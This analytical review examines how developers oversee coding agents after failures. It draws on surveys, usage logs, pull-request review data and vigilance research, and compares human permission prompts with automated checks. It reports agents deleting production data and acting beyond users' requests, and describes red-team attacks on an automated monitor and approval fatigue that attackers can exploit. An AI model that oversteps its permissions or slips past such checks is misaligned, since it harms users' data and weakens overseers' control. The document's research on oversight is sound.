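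The true share of takeovers is almost certainly higher, because the researchers could count one only if the developer mentioned it to the agent. A developer who closed the chat and fixed the code by hand would not be counted. Still, developers usually seem to respond to an everyday failure by correcting the agent and carrying on.

Developers who continued after a session with at least one such episode had a 51.9% chance of another in their next session on the same project, compared with 33.6% after a clean session. Bad commands and wrong paths were especially likely to recur. Developers may have been undercorrecting on a small scale, repairing the result without fixing the cause. The difference could also arise because some projects are harder for agents than others. The percentages leave out anyone who gave up after a bad session, because they had no next session to record.

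### Familiarity and its rivals

Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users rate failures as less serious because they know how to deal with them. If so, their calm is justified for failures they have learned to repair, but having undone a hundred bad edits would not justify the same calm about a production deletion.

But people who are more willing to delegate are also more likely to experience a failure, because they delegate more tasks. If a failure occurs in 1% of tasks, someone who delegates 20 tasks has an 18% chance of encountering it, and someone who delegates 200 has an 87% chance. A survey would then find keen delegators over-represented among people who had experienced the failure, even if no failure had ever changed anyone's mind. Mittal and colleagues' adjustment for differences between participants should remove part of this effect, but it can't remove all of it, because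 the same person may willingly delegate tests but refuse to delegate database work, and so encounter failures mainly in tests.

Adjusting for frequency and length of use only slightly lowered the odds ratio linking awareness of incidents to careless approval, from 3.02 to 2.76. Heavy users probably hear more news about agents, but this could explain the link only if they differ in some way those two measures miss, such as how much time they spend on forums about agents. Careless approval could also come first, since people who approve actions without looking are more likely to have an incident of their own to report.

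Another possibility is that developers who know the risks have shifted their attention from approving prompts to watching what the agent does. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for later studies. Fifty-seven percent of their respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. A developer who does this may reasonably treat the prompts as a formality, as long as the agent's actions are slow enough to interrupt. Some actions may be too fast for that, as when Railway deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds.

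### The users who are missing

All three studies leave out people who gave up on agents. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, Wu and colleagues recruited current ones, and a log records only people who started a session. If failures drive some users away, survivorship bias will make failures look less off-putting than they are, because the users who remain will be those whom failures bother least.

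Mittal and colleagues' published averages put experienced participants' willingness to delegate again at about 3.4 out of 5. For quitting to explain their result, including the people who quit would have to lower that average by 0.87. By a rough calculation, more than a third of everyone who had experienced such failures would have to be missing from the sample, and all of them would have to have answered 1, "extremely unlikely". That is hard to believe of people whose agent flattered them or stopped too early, but less so of people who lost a database.

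*GHAgentCI* (2026) follows GitHub repositories that set up coding agents to run automatically, for instance whenever someone proposes a change. It estimates that 10% of them drop all such automation within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 removed it on the day they adopted it. The removals may have followed failures, a large bill or a decision to run the agent by hand instead. They were not all separate decisions, since 32 repositories of packages for the R programming language stopped on the same day, 13 September 2026.

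General developer surveys include people who have stopped using agents, but don't identify them. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on 1,100 responses from late April, 41% of respondents did not use agents at work. In the same survey, 21% used no AI tools at all, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey, though the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Some of these nonusers may have stopped after a bad experience, but others never started. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 12% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust did not trust AI for most work tasks. The question did not cover whether they had once trusted it more.

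### Why one failure's effect stays hidden

Measuring the effect of a single failure requires knowing what the same developers delegated before and after it, and how similar developers without a failure changed over the same months. The warfarin study had this kind of evidence, with prescriptions dated before and after each bleed and a second group of doctors for comparison, but the agent studies do not. Mittal and colleagues asked about types of failure, and grouped people who had met one once or twice with people who had met it many times. Wu and colleagues did not ask when developers had learned of an incident, so some may have been approving actions carelessly for a year beforehand. The session logs do have dates, but eleven cases of lasting damage are too few to analyse, and the study did not track developers' permission settings from one session to the next.

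Better surveys would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask everyone to judge the same failure, so that some respondents aren't remembering one that involved a scratch file while others imagine one involving a database. They could ask when each respondent's worst agent failure happened, and what approval mode and credentials the agent had the week before, the week after and now. They could also sample from a list of people who used agents a year ago, to include those who have since stopped.

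## Usage records: whether delegation dips after publicised failures

People answering a survey have to remember what they allowed an agent to do months ago, but the companies that sell agents and the sites that host code keep dated records. These could show whether users delegated less in the week an agent's deletion of data made the news. None of the published figures shows a clear dip, but most could not have shown one, because they stop too early or average over several months.

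### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The most detailed records are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

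Both increases can be signs of oversight. Users who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one before it runs. Once they switch approval off, they have to watch the work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving commands to monitoring the work as they gain experience. If they had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

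The two averages don't prove that anyone was watching the auto-approved sessions, though. If people never interrupted those sessions but interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall rate would still be 9%. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), rather than danger. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

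The rise in auto-approve also doesn't show how much any one person changed. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published on 18 February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the start. Someone who quit after a bad session would never have reached that end of the curve. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have found the auto-approve setting yet.

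Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked in each turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of users between January and mid-February changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Publicised failures are unlikely to explain the fall, because the Replit deletion was six months old and Amazon's December outage was not in the news until 20 February.

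### Use rose after trust had fallen

Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, cover a longer period. Between its 2025 survey and a smaller one in late April 2026, the share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31% to 59%, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

According to ADTmag (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, so it closed almost four weeks before Lemkin lost his database. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while favourable views fell from 70% to 60%. Developers therefore became more sceptical before the best-known deletion and took up agents in large numbers after it.

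The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47% by April 2026, and the share who said the same of security fell from 56% to 44%. Still, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

The newest annual survey, with 30,903 responses, appeared in October 2026. Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31% to more than 87%, but the comparison is unreliable. The larger figure includes the 48% who trust AI output when they can easily verify it and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have picked either answer without changing their mind. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question about use and the definition of a professional developer also changed, and that respondents are volunteers, not a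 random sample. Favourable views, at 62%, were close to their 2025 level.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users used coding agents. When they developed with AI, 67% generated code in familiar areas, but only 20% deployed, operated or troubleshot production systems. Without an earlier figure, it is impossible to tell whether developers are keeping AI away from production because of the publicised deletions or had never used it there.

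Traces of agents in public code, such as configuration files and signatures on changes, offer a check on what people say about their own use. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for these traces and found them in an estimated 22% to 29% of projects by 21 February 2026. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an estimate of 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. Their *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) estimates that by early April 2026 the share was 26% to 33% for these older projects and 72% to 76% for projects created since the end of August 2025.

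### Who reads the agents' changes

A team can also react to a failure by reading agents' work more carefully. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before merging it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced the pull requests of 2,860 public projects. Around May 2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. That share fell steadily to about 12% by February 2026, close to the roughly 14% for human-written ones. The median wait before merging an agent's change grew from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

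Review became more common, but unreviewed merges were already declining before July 2025 and continued to decline for months. Part of the decline may have come from more careful projects adopting agents later. Projects that skipped reviews did so selectively, merging 69% of agents' test changes without review but only 25% of their bug fixes. The reviewer was often the person who had started the agent. On average, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests, while the author was the only human involved in 21.5% of the human-written ones.

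Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests that projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. This does not show that the share rose from 12% to 44% in three months, because Amplifying ignores reviews by the account that opened the pull request. Some agents work under the developer's own account, so the count misses the developer's review of their work. That may partly explain why Amplifying found a reviewer for 78.3% of GitHub Copilot's changes and only 33.3% of Claude Code's.

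Estimates of human review vary with how review is defined. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by other agents, so about 30% of all the pull requests had a recorded human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback or edits from a reviewer in 79.1% of 364 merged cases. People can read a change without leaving a comment, so both measures probably understate human attention.

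Maintainers can also be stricter with agents than with colleagues. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), they merged 12% of the agent pull requests that had no third-party approval, compared with 61% of the human ones. Human authors often merged their own work without waiting for approval. Because measures differ this much, only a series that uses the same definition throughout could show a reaction to a failure.

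### Failures and figures side by side

The table lists the publicised failures alongside the figures closest to them. In the September case, a since-deleted Reddit post alleged that Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the allegation on 25 September.

| Publicised failure | Nearest figures | Visible dip? |
|---|---|---|
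| Replit, July 2025 | New adoption on GitHub continued at its fastest rate until September; unreviewed merges kept falling | No |
| DataTalks.Club and Amazon, February and March 2026 | Lower estimate of adoption on GitHub rose from 22% on 21 February to 26% in early April | No |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | 59% used agents in late April; 44.3% of merged agent changes had no human reviewer in May and June | Cannot tell, because neither figure has a close predecessor |
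| Alleged file deletion, September 2026 | Annual survey published on 6 October, with most answers given before the report | Cannot tell |

Adoption on GitHub grew more slowly from September to December 2025, but this was probably not a delayed response to the Replit deletion in July. Growth had stayed at its peak for weeks after the news, and it picked up sharply in early 2026. Robbes and colleagues link the recovery to better models released at the end of 2025, a more likely influence than the July news.

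The GitHub curve is also poorly suited to detecting a retreat from agents. It counts each project from the first trace of an agent and never removes it, so the curve can flatten when fewer projects start using agents but cannot fall. A project that tried an agent once and banned it the next day still counts as an adopter.

Anthropic's figures on auto-approve barely overlap with the dates of the publicised failures. They cover people who joined two months after the Replit deletion, and Anthropic published them before the failures of spring 2026 became news. An updated series would have a break because Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August.

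### How large a dip could go unseen

Even a random sample of 1,100 developers would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Two surveys of that size, one just before a failure and one just after, could differ by four points through chance alone. When 59% of developers use agents, about one user in 14 could stop using them without the drop being distinguishable from chance.

The surveys were ten months apart, so they could have missed a temporary dip. Use rose by 28 points between them, or a little under three points a month. If growth was even, about a third of developers were using agents when the Replit story broke. One in twelve of those users could have stopped within a month, and new users would have replaced them. Half could have stopped in August and returned by spring without changing either survey's results.

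Anthropic's averages could also hide a short reaction. If a news story had led experienced users to auto-approve 30% of their sessions instead of 40% for one week, the average over five months of records would have fallen by less than half a percentage point, assuming sessions were spread evenly over that period.

The reaction may be smaller than any of these examples. In Gallagher's flood study, insurance purchases rose by roughly 3% in places that had only seen the flood on local television. A 3% drop in the number of developers using agents would be less than half of one month's growth in the summer of 2025. The figures are therefore evidence against a large and lasting retreat from agents, but a modest retreat, or a sharp one lasting a few weeks, could easily have happened.

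### Following teams instead of totals

A growing total can also hide large changes in a few teams. Suppose 100 teams each delegate 100 tasks a week, and five of them lose data in an agent failure and halve their delegation. If the other 95 increase theirs by 5%, the weekly total the vendor sees still rises from 10,000 tasks to 10,225.

An event study, built much like the warfarin research, would show whether teams delegate less after a failure. Researchers would align each team's records on the date of its failure and compare the change in delegation with the change in similar teams that had no failure. If the share of sessions auto-approved fell from 50% to 40% in the affected teams but rose from 50% to 55% in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 percentage points. Both groups should use the same product and plan, so that any change to the default settings affects them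 equally.

The baseline should cover a couple of months before the failure. Teams are more likely to have a failure in an unusually busy week, and they would probably delegate less the following week anyway, so comparing only those two weeks would exaggerate the reaction. Delegation should also have been changing at the same pace before the failure in the affected teams and the comparison teams, or the comparison means little. Researchers would have to keep in the data any teams that stop using agents, record their delegation as zero, and follow every team for at least six months. They would also need records of permissions and reviews, since a count of tasks would not show that a team had revoked one dangerous token and carried on delegating.

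The required sample is large but feasible. If teams' delegation typically changes by 30% in either direction from one quarter to the next, researchers would need about 140 teams with a failure and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an average cut of 10%. The public session logs contained about one case of hard-to-reverse damage per 1,870 sessions, so finding 140 such cases would take roughly 260,000 sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in a later study, but they came from some 235,000 people. That is fewer than two sessions each on average, and an event study would need many sessions from the same teams.

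Publicised failures are harder to study because the news reaches almost everyone at once. Researchers could compare users of the tool in the story with users of its rivals, but the rivals' users read the same news and may react too. A better comparison would be between teams in one company, if a security bulletin reached some of them a few weeks before the rest.

Outsiders could attempt a rougher version with public code. Robbes and colleagues point out that some projects store their agents' configuration files alongside the code, including settings for which actions an agent may take without permission. Each edit has a date, so researchers could count how many projects tightened those permissions in the weeks around a publicised deletion, and how many later loosened them. They would miss developers who keep such settings on their own machines.

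## A test of 1,053 reviewers: oversight that depends on vigilance

Usage records can show how often people let an agent act without asking, but not how carefully they read its requests when it does ask. Anthropic tested this before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

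Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked about the same share however long the session was.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The commands the check allowed also seem to have been harder for testers to catch. Testers refused 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked, but that 5% is only six people.

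In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because if one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.95%. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of those the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language and is easy to change before the work begins. Many people who reject a plan probably want a different design and haven't spotted a danger, but they must at least have read it.

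Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic published the study in its announcement of the product change that the study supports. The company benefits if customers accept the change, since it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience. It calls the participants professional testers, but the caption of a chart described by the independent developer Simon Willison calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who tests apps for a living may not recognise a dangerous shell command.

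The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code and data weren't theirs. A developer would probably read a command more carefully if it could delete their own database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. If they were mostly people who clicked quickly, they might have missed it early in the session too. The announcement doesn't describe how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

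A fair comparison must also include the rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At 500 actions a day, that would mean about two false alarms, which most teams could tolerate.

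Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that the company's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted production data. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the two modes are equally safe.

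Other evidence supports the finding that approval is a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Inattention is only part of the problem, because even an alert reviewer could approve that command.

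### Why people miss rare dangers

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of vigilance in 1948 with tasks that had people watch or listen for occasional signals. Detection declined markedly after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025).

Signals in the classic vigilance experiments were brief, so a person whose mind wandered for a moment could miss one for good. A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, which makes it more like a medical scan or an X-ray of a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out this difference between screening and vigilance tasks.

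People miss rare targets in those tasks too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. The effect also appears in radiologists and airport screeners, and training doesn't remove it. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, dangerous prompts are 20 times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's rarest condition.

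Reliable automation makes the problem worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing automation failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied. They called this complacency. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise attributes complacency to competition for attention. Developers usually answer prompts while doing something else, and an agent that makes a destructive mistake once in a few thousand actions will seem constantly reliable.

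A similar decline may occur in code review over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments could have been right.

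### Whether an incident restores alertness

In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. A deleted database is both an interruption and a harsh form of feedback, so it should make reviewers more alert at first. A month later, usually all that remains is a reminder to read every prompt carefully, and Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

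Research on rare targets also suggests that a vivid failure temporarily helps reviewers. People find more targets when they believe targets are common, and a vivid failure makes dangerous commands seem common. No published study seems to have measured how well developers read prompts before and after a real incident, so how long the benefit lasts is a guess. The obstetricians who switched delivery methods after a complication stopped doing so within three days, and most of the extra testing by emergency doctors came in the first ten days. Those studies measured choices rather than detection, but an effect lasting days or weeks seems plausible for reviewers.

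A reviewer can also refuse more dangerous prompts without becoming any better at recognising them. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how much more suspicious the reviewer finds dangerous prompts than harmless ones on average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious a prompt has to look before the reviewer refuses it. Klein and Feltmate describe a long dispute over which of the two changes as people tire. A third possibility is that people stop looking.

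Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how well people distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, if we treat its testers and ordinary users as one group. They refuse 13.6% of dangerous prompts and about 3% of harmless ones. On a standard bell curve, these shares correspond to cut-offs of −1.10 and −1.88. The difference, d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds apart, and at 0.78 it is low. If an incident made people more suspicious but no more discerning, and they refused 27.2% of dangerous prompts (a cut-off of −0.61), they would also refuse about 8% of harmless ones (−0.61 − 0.78 = −1.39). At 500 harmless prompts a day, needless refusals would rise from 15 to 41. Few teams would tolerate that for long, so the extra caution would probably fade even if everyone remembered the incident.

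### A team with 500 prompts a day

Suppose a team answers 500 permission prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. This is a much higher risk than the earlier example of one destructive act in 2,000 sessions, because a session can contain many prompts. A dangerous prompt appears every four days on average. If people catch 13.6% of them, the other 86.4% get through, or one every 4.6 days. The table applies the same calculation to several changes the team could make after an incident.

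| Change after the incident | Prompts people read each day | One dangerous command gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4.6 days |
| Reviewers become twice as alert (27.2% caught) | 500 | 5.5 days |
| Narrower permissions remove half of the dangerous prompts | About 500 | 9.3 days |
| An automated check replaces the reviewers (89% caught) | Few | 36 days |
| The automated check and the reviewers both examine everything | 500 | 38 days |
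| The automated check, with half of the dangerous prompts removed | Few | 73 days |

Doubling the reviewers' alertness gains the team less than a day because the reviewers start from such a low rate. If the effect lasts two weeks, they stop only about half an additional dangerous command on average. Removing half the hazards helps more, even if the reviewers stay as inattentive as before.

These intervals depend on the rates from Anthropic's study and assume that the remaining dangers are as easy to catch as the ones removed. A careful team might catch 40% of dangerous prompts, and then one would get through every 6.7 days. That team would still be better off with the check, unless the check performed far worse on the team's commands than on those in the study.

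### More prompts or better ones

After a failure, the most obvious change is to require more approvals, as Amazon did when it added a second reviewer for changes to its most important retail systems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains how this can backfire when one person has to review every request. It compares a system that asks a person to approve five actions a day with one that asks for 500 approvals. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person in the second system may be approving without reading, and an attacker can hide a malicious action among the others. The paper's results come from a model of fatigue, not from tests on people.

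Prompting people less often does not guarantee that they review more carefully, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven.

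Most of them had postponed the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. A software team that responds to a deletion by adding an "ask" rule for database commands may also approve unrequested commands when prompted, whereas a "never" rule would settle the decision in advance.

The much higher detection rates in Yan's study don't show that its participants were more careful than Anthropic's testers. Unrequested actions were common in the study, making up 39% of what participants saw. Many were also matters of taste, such as $12 travel insurance.

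A prompt can also help people catch unsafe requests by giving them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. It was 24.2% when the prompt used those facts to state plainly what the action would do.

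The last improvement could be due to chance, but the combined effect of the added information was large. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 seconds with the full explanation. At 33 seconds each, answering 500 prompts would take more than four and a half hours, whereas 20 a day would take 11 minutes. Prompts with the full explanation are therefore practical only if the team first reduces the number of prompts, for example by asking for approval of a whole plan or database change.

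Hossain and colleagues warn that even with the best version, people may rely too much on a summary they can't check, which is why their prompt links each statement to the recorded events. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 8% to 14%.

### Safeguards that need less attention

Narrower permissions prevent some dangerous requests from succeeding. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands such as recursive deletes outright and let auto mode judge the rest, according to Vorwerck. But such restrictions need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A team that tires of this work may turn the sandbox off, so a narrow restriction on production credentials may last longer than a strict sandbox around everything.

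Reversible actions are useful because nobody has to recognise the danger in advance. If the team in the example could undo 80% of its dangerous commands and its reviewers still caught only 13.6%, an irreversible one would get through every 23 days. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about permission requests, and recommends making it clearer which actions can be undone. This would also help reviewers decide where to focus their attention. But a team can't undo a leaked password or an email to customers. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

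Automated checks don't tire, but Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have got through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the examples Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't. Those attacks were more malicious than an agent's typical mistake. Ordinary requests can also cause trouble when the user hasn't said which servers or files the agent is allowed to touch. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, and Yan reports that the automated check let through some actions that went too far.

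Another method, used at airports, is to test screeners while they work. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students searching for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real images contained a T. Adding 50 test images that all contained a T, followed by feedback, improved detection in the real images without noticeably increasing false alarms.

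The tests helped mainly by making the target seem more common, and the benefit depended on how closely they resembled the real targets. When the students searched for both T and O, frequent tests with one letter did little to help them find the other. A software team that planted only obvious deletion commands might therefore train people to spot those but not a request to use the wrong token.

Results from other studies are mixed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted images did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also raised false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, which counts against adding a delay to every prompt. Such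 a delay is one of the easier kinds of "strategic friction", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes for keeping reviewers engaged. The paper also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, which is closer to the breaks that worked in Mackworth's experiments.

Planted prompts would be useful even if they didn't improve detection, because they measure it. A team that plants five harmless fakes a day would have 100 results after 20 days. If people refused 14 of them, the team would know that its true detection rate was probably between 7% and 21%, and could stop relying on its prompts. Without the test, it would learn of a missed danger only when something broke. The fakes must not execute if someone approves them, and managers shouldn't punish people for their individual results, or reviewers will refuse everything.

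### What people are still needed for

Anthropic's test asked people to recognise a dangerous command, but developers more often step in for other reasons. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a bad or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% intervened because of a risky or destructive command.

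An automated check can compare an action with the user's request, but it can't account for what the user forgot to mention. A person may know, for example, that the sales team is about to show the test site to a customer, so now is a bad time to rebuild it. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. If a developer only clicks "no", the agent may try to reach the same bad goal with another command.

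People contribute most of this knowledge before or after the agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts with configuration and planning and continues through checking the results. Developers can decide calmly in advance that no agent should hold production credentials, but when they respond to a prompt, they have to judge one use of those credentials in the middle of other work.

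Human review also protects against flaws in the automated check. A flaw in a widely used check can expose thousands of teams in the same week, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Different reviewers make different mistakes, so some of them may notice an attack that exploits the flaw. In Anthropic's study, however, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Those people were answering routine prompts for a project that wasn't theirs, and a database administrator with time set aside to read one production change would have a better chance.

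Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision. The Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is a good reason for a named person to approve a few high-stakes changes, but being responsible doesn't make danger easier to see. In Wu's survey, developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than other developers to approve six of the seven types of agent action without close review.

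Reviewers may do better with something concrete to inspect. Developers in the same survey who read the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, though they may have been more careful people already. Conditions in the study by Hossain and colleagues were favourable, since people had only 12 requests to judge and half were unsafe, but even with the best prompt they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones.
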